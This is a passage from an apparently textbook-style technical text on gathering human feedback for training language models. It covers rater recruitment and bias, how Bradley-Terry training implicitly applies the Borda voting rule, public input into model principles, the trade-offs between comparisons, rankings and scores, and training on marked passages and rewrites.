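The noise is twice as large as the differences between raters, but it hardly matters because it averages out over 10,000 labels. More labels from the same 20 raters would not average out their leanings, so even with unlimited labels the standard error would still be about 2.24. Going from 1,000 raters to 10,000 brings a much smaller gain and requires training ten times as many people. With only one label from each, the developer also could not tell a rater's leaning from noise.

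The formula assumes that the developer draws raters at random from the target population. Suppose instead that the raters come from a freelancing site whose users rate blunt refusals 5 points higher, on average, than the public does. The typical error is then the square root of the sum of 5² and the variance, which is 5.01 points with 1,000 of these raters and 5 points with an unlimited number. Twenty people drawn at random from the public would give a smaller typical error.

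Reducing this bias requires different recruitment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) recommends borrowing methods from survey research. A developer should define the target population, set quotas for its main groups, recruit through several channels and record raters' backgrounds. The developer can then give more weight to judgements from groups that the pool underrepresents.

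Weighting makes the average judgement less precise. If 20 of 100 raters come from a group that makes up half the population, those 20 people must supply half of the weighted average. If opinions vary equally within both groups, the result is only as precise as an average from 64 people recruited in the right proportions. Weighting also corrects only for characteristics that the developer recorded. Older people on a freelancing site may differ from other older people, and giving them more weight won't correct for that difference.

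A reward model learns many patterns at once, and some need more raters than others. Raters probably differ more on political prompts than on arithmetic. A developer could run a small pilot in which each rater judges several similar answers, estimate the two standard deviations for each kind of prompt, and recruit more raters for the kinds where they differ most.

The developer must also decide how many raters judge each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, although a vote among three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Measuring disagreement requires more than one label per item, but *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarisation improved little beyond about 20 raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found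 that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses on each of fewer items could make comparisons between two models more reproducible.

Those estimates can be too low if they ignore that the same person judges many items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure for a dataset of safety ratings. These studies concern measurement and evaluation, so they do not show that training needs 100 labels per prompt. A reasonable compromise is to collect one label on most prompts and many on a small shared set, as Community Alignment did with some of its prompts.

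### How pooled comparisons can reverse a majority

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a question. A is one line long, B is a paragraph and C fills a page. Sixty raters like brevity and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 want some detail and rank them B, C, A. If every rater compares every pair, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0.

A majority vote on each pair puts A first. But if the developer pools all the individual choices and trains a reward model on them, B gets the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of training ranks answers by their Borda count, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other answers:

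| Answer | Share against the other two answers | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The result follows from how the Bradley-Terry model fits scores. An answer's score rises when it wins more often than the model predicts and falls when it wins less often. The score stops changing when the answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest actual average win rate gets the highest score.

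In the example, the fitted scores are 0 for C, 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% of them chose A. If the reference model is equally likely to write A or B and the penalty β is 0.1, the best policy writes B about 21 times as often as A.

This may be a good outcome, since 40 raters put A last and nobody put B last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and report the standard criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. A developer could defend either choice, but many make it without realising they have used a voting rule.

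The result also depends on which answers the developer included. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Adding C put B first, even though no rater ranked C first. If the model had generated four near-identical versions of A alongside B and C, and raters had no preference among the copies, A would come first again. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which readily produce many paraphrases of one answer.

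Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 raters who like brevity falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but users or campaigners who care about a model's political answers might.

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a model that can score each answer independently. A real reward model has to generalise from limited data, which can produce stranger results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley-Terry training can rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse.

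Many datasets also contain only one rater's choice for each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training then respects the majority on each pair, but that majority is only one person. In the example, the single label comparing A with B would favour B 40% of the time.

### Other ways to combine judgements

A developer who wants A to win can take the majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. Majority voting also treats a 51–49 split as unanimous. That is acceptable when raters are checking a fact and the minority has probably made mistakes, but it hides the disagreement that a developer studying public opinion wants to see.

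Majority votes and pooled choices don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of 80 well-off students and raises it by 30 points for each of 20 poorer students. Average satisfaction rises by 5.2 points, but 80 of the 100 students prefer the answer that leaves the grant out.

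Averaging ratings can account for how strongly people prefer one response to another, if 30 points means roughly the same to each person. It also gives more influence to people with extreme views, including those who exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many the developer collects.

Group weighting gives some raters' judgements more influence, either to match the population or to protect a minority. If people like the 40 who preferred B make up 55% of the target population, weighting them to match makes B the majority choice. This is a statistical correction, but giving poorer students more weight than their share of the population is a decision about fairness that the developer should be able to explain.

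Rater-specific models postpone the decision about how to combine raters' judgements. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few shared patterns of preference and represents each rater as a mixture of them. Once the patterns are learned, a new rater needs to make only a few comparisons. The developer can then assemble a simulated jury and choose how its members vote. Unless each user gets a different model, someone still has to choose the voting rule, but the choice is visible. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, instead build the voting rule into training, using losses that approximate rules other than Borda.

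Another option is to keep the whole distribution of opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested these models on Anthropic's early data, without labels showing which comparisons rewarded helpfulness and which harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time.

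One of the new models did so 32% of the time when it used the middle of each range, but only 13% when it used a score near the bottom. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from using the lower score, which penalizes answers that some comparisons strongly opposed. The researchers did not train policies on the reward models' scores.

Developers who keep each rater's original judgement can later change the rule they use to combine them. Xu and colleagues recommend releasing these individual judgements. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and plain error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. They also argue that developers should preserve disagreement as valuable in itself, even where it doesn't improve a model, but acknowledge that it is still hard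 in practice to tell a genuine difference of opinion from a mistake.

When only one answer is possible, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue a single ruling and record the dissenting opinions. This is useful to a developer who expects to revise judgements, because the dissenting rater's reasons may later show why the majority was wrong.

### Asking the public for principles

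A developer can also widen participation by asking people what rules a model should follow. In Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers using a list of principles that the developer normally writes. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write that list. The participants matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

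Participants proposed principles and voted on each other's, casting 38,252 votes. The software sorted people with similar voting patterns into two groups. For each principle, the researchers multiplied the share of support in one group by the share in the other, and kept principles that scored at least about 0.72. A principle with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475 and fails, even if the first group is twice as large and 80% of all participants therefore support it.

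The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other using Anthropic's. The lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

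Surprisingly, its answers to opinion questions were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give opinions. Following the public's request for impartiality may therefore make a model's answers less like the public's own. The study did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles, and it left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

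OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different process, based on examples. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several contentious prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which may have raised the agreement.

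OpenAI changed the document to address some of the differences, and postponed or rejected others after an internal review. In Coyne's terms, participants provided evidence but OpenAI kept the authority, and it did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

Critics of public participation in AI say this is common. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), which examines public agencies, argues that participation has become an effective way to document what communities want but does not limit what institutions do. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes much public input of this kind as tokenism, because nobody has to act on it. Such input can show where a model's behaviour clashes with people's values, but settling a conflict between values requires a body with the power to decide.

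The opposite worry is that the public might have too much power over dissenters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a collective constitution imposes the majority's principles on everyone. Huang and colleagues' scoring rule offers some protection, since each large group can block a proposal. But it protects only the groups the software finds, and a small minority spread across both groups can still lose every vote.

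*The urban right to AI* (2026) considers more practical objections to public participation in urban AI. It answers the objection that participation costs too much by arguing that harmful or illegitimate systems are expensive too. It also argues that ordinary people don't need technical expertise to set goals and acceptable risks, since experts can handle the technical details. It accepts that organised interests may capture the process. Random selection makes this harder than open invitations do, because a campaign group cannot simply send its members.

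Raters still need to judge individual answers when the public chooses the principles. Two people who voted for "Be impartial" may disagree about whether a particular answer about an election is impartial. A developer could use a public process to set a rule, experts to check facts, and a varied pool of raters to find cases where the rule gives bad results. To give the public real authority, the developer would have to promise in advance to adopt the public's decision on a clearly defined question, and to publish its reasons if it broke that promise.

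## Choosing between comparisons, rankings and ratings

The developer must decide what to ask raters about the model's answers. Raters can pick the better of two answers, say how much better it is, put several answers in order, or score each one separately. The choice affects how much raters have to read, what the dataset can record and which losses the developer can train with.

### What each form of judgement records

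A judgement with N equally likely outcomes gives log2(N) bits of information, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Four answers can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so a ranking gives at most log2(24), or about 4.6 bits.

| Form | What it records | What it discards | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | Which answer is better | How much better, and whether either is good | 1 bit |
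| Choice with a tie option | Also whether the rater sees no difference | The size of any difference | 1.6 bits |
| Choice with three strengths each way | Which is better and roughly by how much | Whether either is good | 2.6 bits |
| Ranking of four answers | The full order | The gaps between neighbours, and whether even the top answer is good | 4.6 bits |
| One overall score out of five | How good one answer is | Small differences, and which fault lowered the score | 2.3 bits per answer |
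| Five separate scores out of five | How good one answer is in five respects | How much each quality matters | 11.6 bits per answer |

Real judgements carry less information than their format allows. If raters give almost every answer a 4 or a 5, a five-point score carries about one bit at most. If a rater picks the better of two answers only 73% of the time, each choice provides about 0.16 bits of information on which is better. Scores for separate qualities also overlap, because an answer full of factual errors will rarely score highly for helpfulness.

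Lambert's *Preference Data* also describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chatbots offer. Each rating records one bit about a single answer, and some training methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can use it without a second answer for comparison.

### The six pairs inside a ranking

When a rater ranks answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, the developer gets six preference pairs, but three of them (A over B, B over C and C over D) imply the other three. If the rater instead compared each pair separately, the six choices could produce 64 patterns of labels, 40 of which contain a contradiction, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking can produce only the other 24.

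Errors also come in groups. A rater who misreads C may get all three pairs containing C wrong. A rater who finds A excellent and B, C and D equally useless still has to put those three in some order, which adds three pairs that reflect no real preference.

A developer who counts the six pairs as six independent judgements will therefore overestimate how much evidence they provide. One remedy, used by Ouyang and colleagues, is to keep the pairs in one training batch and average their losses, so that each ranked prompt counts once.

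### Adding strength to the loss

Write d for the winner's score minus the loser's. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), whether the rater found the winner slightly better or far better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes three common ways of adding strength. Here each one handles a "much better" label, with the push showing how hard training tries to widen the gap:

| Loss | Formula for "much better" | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 3 |
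|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − 3) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | −3 log σ(d) | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Soft label | −0.95 log σ(d) − 0.05 log σ(−d) | 0.45 | about 0 |

The margin loss keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores after the plain loss has almost stopped doing so. The scaled loss counts the pair three times. The soft label assumes a 95% chance that the winner is better, so it widens the gap only to about 2.9 and would narrow a larger one.

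Developers set the 3 and the 0.95 by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* argues that these losses don't explain how people choose between "slightly better" and "much better", and proposes learning the values from the data. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) suggests putting numbers in the raters' guidelines, for example by defining "slightly better" as 70%. The soft label would then at least be based on a definition the rater had read.

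*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared three of these losses on the same data. Raters scored two answers separately, then chose which was better and by how much, with three strengths of preference in each direction. Reward models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

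This is weak evidence for recording strength. Policies trained with the same three losses built into DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test using difficult user requests, with a margin of error of nearly three points. The team also stopped using RewardBench for its next dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best models had nearly perfect scores and that the test had flaws, such as formatting differences between its right and wrong mathematics answers.

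Raters may also use the words differently. In the newer dataset, which contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, judgements from raters hired through Scale AI clustered around "better", while those from raters hired through the translation company Translated clustered around the middle. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that Translated's multilingual prompts were easier. If the raters differ only in how they use the words, a scaled loss gives one company's raters more influence for no good reason.

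### What to do with ties

The plain Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so developers usually discard them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested two older statistical models that give ties their own probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, a rater declares a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)  
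P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)  
P(tie) = whatever remains

Here d is A's score minus B's, and α is the threshold for noticing a difference. The researchers set α to about 1.1, so that equally good answers tie half the time. If A scores two points higher, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4% and they tie 25%. Training on a tie label pulls the two scores together, and training on a win label is equivalent to using a margin loss with a margin of α. The Davidson model behaves similarly, but makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

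Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the policy worse. The two new versions performed as well as DPO trained only on pairs with a clear preference, and stayed closer to the reference model. The researchers chose the tied pairs automatically, based on similar quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people declare the ties.

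A tie option is most useful when only one rater sees each pair. A rater who must choose between equally good answers will pick more or less at random, and the dataset will record that pick as a real preference. With several raters, random picks tend to cancel out. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out the tie option so that raters would look harder for small differences, and had three to five people judge each pair.

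But an average near zero can also mean that some raters firmly prefer A and others firmly prefer B. A tie loss would treat that split as indifference. The two HelpSteer teams excluded such pairs from reward-model training, along with pairs on which raters disagreed widely. In the 2024 dataset, discarding these pairs and any outlying judgements raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88. This filtering may also have removed real differences in taste.

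### Training on scores

A reward model can learn scores directly through regression:

loss = (predicted score − rater's score)²

With separate scores, the model predicts one number for each quality, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* used five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench and one trained on all five qualities scored 92.4, both close to the 92.7 from scaled comparisons. Training on helpfulness scores first and then on scaled comparisons gave the best result, 93.7.

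Ratings have a practical advantage because a predicted helpfulness of 4 out of 4 means roughly the same thing on any prompt. A developer can therefore use a model that predicts ratings to remove every training example it rates below 3. Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry scores from their best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

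Scoring each quality separately shows whether an answer lost marks for its facts or its length, and lets a developer change how much each quality counts without collecting new data. But a higher score isn't always better, since a verbosity score of 5 might be ideal for a tutorial and far too high for a yes-or-no question.

Scores are also coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A developer who made pairs only from differences in score would miss those preferences.

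### When scores and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported that scores and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca, an early model with 7 billion parameters. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers averaged three people's scores for each answer, rounded the result, and checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the one that most of the pair's three comparison raters chose.

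Most of the mismatches were mild. For 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner, which rounding makes more likely. The methods picked opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs.

Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth comparison rater agreed with the other three 62.7% of the time, counting cases where only one side said "equal" as half an agreement. By the same rule, scores and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Three people's combined judgement should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect, but the data can't separate that effect from the change of raters.

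The HelpSteer2 raters scored and compared the same answers. The strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Doing both tasks in one sitting probably made their judgments more consistent, but the result suggests that scores and comparisons usually agree.

The feedback format can still affect which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, with GPT-3.5 providing both kinds of feedback, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the two reward models' picks did about equally well. A developer who collects only comparisons for training should therefore also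 evaluate the policy with some separately collected scores.

### One disagreement, several lessons

Suppose two answers explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old. Answer A tells a lively story but says the astronauts stayed on the moon for a week. Answer B is accurate but dull. A rater who scores them separately from 0 to 4 gives answer A a 2 for accuracy, a 4 for tone and a 2 overall. She gives answer B a 4 for accuracy, a 2 for tone and a 3 overall. But when she sees them side by side, she finds answer B so dull that she picks answer A as "slightly better".

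| Training method | What it learns from this pair |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry or DPO | A is better, with no limit on the gap |
| Margin of 1 | A is better, with a stronger push towards a gap above 1 |
| Scaled loss, weight 1 | The same as the plain loss, since this is the lowest strength |
| Soft label of 65% | A is better by 0.62 |
| Tie loss, if the developer records the conflict as a tie | A and B are equally good |
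| Regression on overall scores | B is better by 1 |
| DPO on a pair made from the overall scores | B is better, with no limit on the gap |
| Regression on separate scores | B is better if accuracy counts for more than half, and A if tone does |

Training can magnify the difference. If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer and the penalty β is 0.1, the soft label leads to a policy that writes A nearly 500 times as often as B, while the overall scores lead to one that writes B about 22,000 times as often as A. The 22,000 figure depends partly on the scoring scale, so a developer who switches from comparisons to scores needs to adjust β too.

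The rater answered two different questions, so she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Her two labels would cancel out if they went into the same set of preference pairs. The separate scores are more useful here because they show that A's problem is factual, which a developer who cares about accuracy can act on. If the rater could edit A, she would only need to correct the length of the stay.

### Comparing importance across prompts

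A choice between answers to one prompt doesn't show how much that prompt matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that has slightly better style on two others. Counting wins favours the second model. They prove that no method can always find the preferred model from such choices. Two people could agree on the better answer to every prompt, and so produce identical data, but want different models because one cares more about medicine.

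Their solution was to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected 25,000 of these judgements from five raters, who said the question added roughly 6–10% to their time. They then trained the model to match the amounts:

loss = (score of better answer − score of worse answer − amount)²

A version of DPO using this loss produced the preferred answer to unseen prompts 51.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary DPO (51.1%). When prompts were weighted by the amounts raters would pay, it scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO scored 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style. This pattern is roughly what the method should produce, since it gives up small improvements for important ones. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the five raters' sense of what matters may not be widely shared.

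Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numbers altogether. A labeller sees two preference pairs, often from different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

loss = −log σ( gap between A and B − gap between C and D )

Training holds the second gap fixed during each update. Otherwise, it could reduce the loss by scoring D above C, which would reverse the weaker preference. The researchers also capped the margin and calculated it from a slowly changing copy of the policy, because the loss was unstable without these measures.

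They used about two of these comparisons for every original preference, and tried two ways of choosing them. One method gave each preference equal representation by matching it with two weaker ones. The other drew pairs of preferences at random, so strong preferences appeared more often on the winning side. They first derived the labels from AI-generated quality scores, and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

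| Training method | Accuracy at predicting preferences | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with margins from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO with the scaled loss | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Equal representation gave the most accurate preference predictions but led to worse answers than random pairs. It classified more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones, which probably matter more to a reader. Random pairs led to the best answers, but their lead over margins taken directly from the scores was within the experiment's uncertainty.

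In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from a set of 5,000. Responses from the model trained using random pairs were preferred to those from plain DPO 62.2% of the time, versus 56.9% for score-based margins. However, a reward model did the judging. On AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Neither test involved human raters. The researchers argue that people find comparisons easier than numerical ratings, which is plausible when they compare two answers to the same prompt. People may find it much harder to judge whether the gap in quality between a better and a worse poem is larger than the gap between a correct and a wrong tax answer.

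### Matching the form to the task and the budget

Reading takes up much of a rater's time. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average answer was 1,695 characters and followed 2,638 characters of conversation. At six characters a word, a rater would read about 700 words to score one answer, 1,000 to compare two, 1,600 to rank four, and 2,000 to make two comparisons from different conversations. Ranking four answers takes about 1.6 times as much reading as one comparison and can yield up to 4.6 times the information. Ranking's advantage shrinks if the answers are so long that raters forget the first by the time they finish the fourth.

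| Task | Suitable form | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Style and open-ended writing | Two-way choice with strength | Raters may use the strength words differently |
| Short answers that are cheap to generate | Ranking of about four | Careless ordering in the middle |
| Filtering data or tracking quality over time | Overall score | Misses small differences |
| Answers where facts and tone may conflict | Separate scores, from raters who know each quality | More questions, and someone must choose the weights |
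| Prompts where some errors are far more serious than others | Choice plus an amount that is comparable across prompts | Little evidence from large groups of raters |
| Feedback from a product's users | Thumbs up or down | Little detail, and only from users who bother |

For a general-purpose dataset on a modest budget, a sensible default is to ask raters which of two answers they prefer and how strongly. If the question about strength adds 10% to the cost of each judgement, the same budget buys about 9% fewer comparisons. The developer can discard the strength ratings later, but can't recover them if raters never recorded them. Raters could also give separate scores on a small shared sample to help the developer learn why they prefer one answer.

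A pilot can show whether the extra detail is worth its cost. The developer could give two similar groups of raters the same number of paid hours, ask each for a different form of judgement, and train a reward model on each set. The developer should then test both models on new judgements in both forms, so that neither has the advantage of a familiar test. The pilot needs to happen before the main contract begins. Lambert says a typical contract delivers data weekly over about six weeks, with more of the early batches discarded than the later ones, and puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. Lambert also warns that data which doesn't fit the training system often goes stale.

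## Collecting marked passages, critiques and rewrites

A rater can rewrite a faulty answer herself. If she only marks passages or writes a critique, another person or, often, a language model has to use her feedback to write a better version. Either way, the new version forms a preference pair with the original.

### One flawed answer, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a model explains the moon landing to a 6-year-old like this: "Two astronauts first landed on the moon in 1959. Only a stupid child would think it is made of cheese. They brought some rocks home."

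This text, draft 0, gives the wrong year for the landing, which was in 1969, and its second sentence is rude. Draft 1 corrects only the year. Draft 2 also replaces the rude sentence with "It is made of rock, not cheese."

| Feedback | What the rater supplies | Pairs for training |
|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | "Answer B is better" | B over draft 0 |
| Marked passages | "1959" marked as wrong, the second sentence marked as rude | Draft 1 over draft 0, and draft 2 over draft 1 |
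| Critique | "It was 1969, and the remark about children is rude." | Draft 2 over draft 0 |
| Rewrite | The text of draft 2 | Draft 2 over draft 0 |

Answer B probably also differs from draft 0 in length, wording and structure, so the first pair doesn't show which difference mattered. If B had a worse fault, the annotator would prefer draft 0, and training on that pair would make the wrong year and the insult more likely. The marked passages give one pair for each fault. A critique can give the same two pairs if the model makes the corrections one at a time.

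The last three kinds of feedback also produce a text that the policy could learn to imitate, but imitation is risky when the correction is incomplete. If the rater notices only the year, draft 1 is still better than draft 0, but a policy trained to imitate draft 1 learns to insult children. The preference pair doesn't favour the insult, because both drafts contain it.

### Repairing marked passages one at a time

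In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) built a dataset from marked passages. They collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and had GPT-4.1 write difficult questions about them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then wrote two answers to each question.

In a pilot, three raters explained in their own words why they liked or disliked passages. The researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as wordiness or a factual error. Four new raters then highlighted passages, ticked the reasons that applied and chose the better of two answers. The researchers asked them to highlight whatever they would point out to someone who had to check the problem quickly.

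In the dataset's 277 answers, raters marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked. The marked passages averaged about 80 words, so many were whole sentences or paragraphs. When all four raters worked on the same 100 items, they agreed moderately about which answer was better but hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. The researchers point out that nobody had asked the raters to find every fault, so a rater might well accept a colleague's marks. They did not test this, but a developer could easily do so by showing raters each other's marks.

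The same Llama model then repaired its own answers. Its prompt contained the source document, the answer, and all of one rater's marks and reasons. The researchers instructed it to fix the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and print the whole answer after each repair. It could adjust neighbouring words to keep the text smooth. The researchers discarded and regenerated any chain of repairs in which a single step changed several separate places. An answer with five disliked passages produced six versions and five pairs, each with the later version as the winner.

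The team fine-tuned copies of Llama on different kinds of data and had four people compare the models' answers to 40 new prompts. The team summarised the results as Elo ratings, where a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between the two.

| Training data | Elo from people | Elo from an automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
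| Choices between two sampled answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and its first repair | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and its final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent versions, cut to the same number of pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| All adjacent versions | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all adjacent versions should beat the one trained on ordinary choices about 73% of the time, but there were so few comparisons that the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from 4 to 247 points. Its lead over the model trained on originals and final rewrites could easily be due to chance. The step-by-step chain may therefore be unnecessary, since a model can produce a final rewrite in one step.

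The experiment also lacks a control in which a copy of Llama learns from rewrites made without human feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the model a second attempt. The researchers suggest letting a language model mark the passages but did not test this. They also tested only one 8-billion-parameter model on one kind of task, answering questions from a document.

No one checked that every repair was an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-repaired answer may be inconsistent in style or purpose, and therefore worse than the previous version. For example, if a rater marks two paragraphs as too formal, repairing only the first leaves an answer that changes tone halfway through.

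### Why one changed passage focuses the training

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so DPO's score for an answer is also a sum, with one term for each token.

Write D for how much training has changed the log-probability of a passage, given the words before it. For draft 1 over draft 0, the difference between the two scores is:

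β × [ D(opening) − D(opening) + D(1969) − D(1959) + D(rest after 1969) − D(rest after 1959) ]

Both drafts begin with "Two astronauts first landed on the moon in" after the same prompt. The two terms for this opening cancel exactly, so the pair does not train the policy to change it. The next two terms contain the correction.

The rest of the text is also identical, but it follows a different year in each version. The policy may give "Only a stupid child" a slightly different probability after 1969 than after 1959, so the last two terms may not cancel exactly. Training can then reduce the loss in a useless way, by making the insult more likely after the right year and less likely after the wrong one. If the year has little effect on what follows, the terms should nearly cancel, and most of the training signal will apply to the year. With answer B, almost nothing cancels, because the two texts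 diverge near the start.

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive this result for models that extract structured records from text. In their data, a correct and an incorrect record may differ by a single label, surrounded by brackets and field names. They show that ordinary DPO can apply much of its update to the brackets and field names that follow the wrong label.

They also point out that DPO's loss can fall while the better answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on how probable that answer is relative to the worse one. If training halves the probability of draft 1 and cuts that of draft 0 to a tenth, draft 1 is five times as likely relative to draft 0 as before. The loss falls, although the policy now writes the corrected text half as often. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be worse than either draft.

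CH-Wang and colleagues met this danger in practice when they used plain DPO on adjacent versions and training sometimes collapsed. They chose a variant called APO-down for their rewritten pairs, which suits pairs of very similar answers.

Other researchers change how individual tokens contribute to the loss. *TD-DPO* (2026), which concerns conversations used in autism therapy, gives changed and shared tokens separate weights. Fodeh and colleagues add a term that raises the probability of correct tokens when the policy's confidence in them is low. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a DPO loss that starts where the two texts diverge and covers only the replaced passage. For draft 1, only the two terms for the year would remain. The paper's main method is to imitate the corrected passage, and it leaves a systematic comparison of the two methods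 to future work.

### From a critique to a rewrite

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to turn critiques into training data. For each Reddit post, a person wrote feedback on a model's summary, and the model used that feedback to write 20 new versions. A second program chose the version whose meaning was closest to the feedback. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the chosen versions.

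The researchers wrote all the feedback themselves, and only 100 pieces of it. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 51% of the time, compared with 35% for the model that had written the original summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

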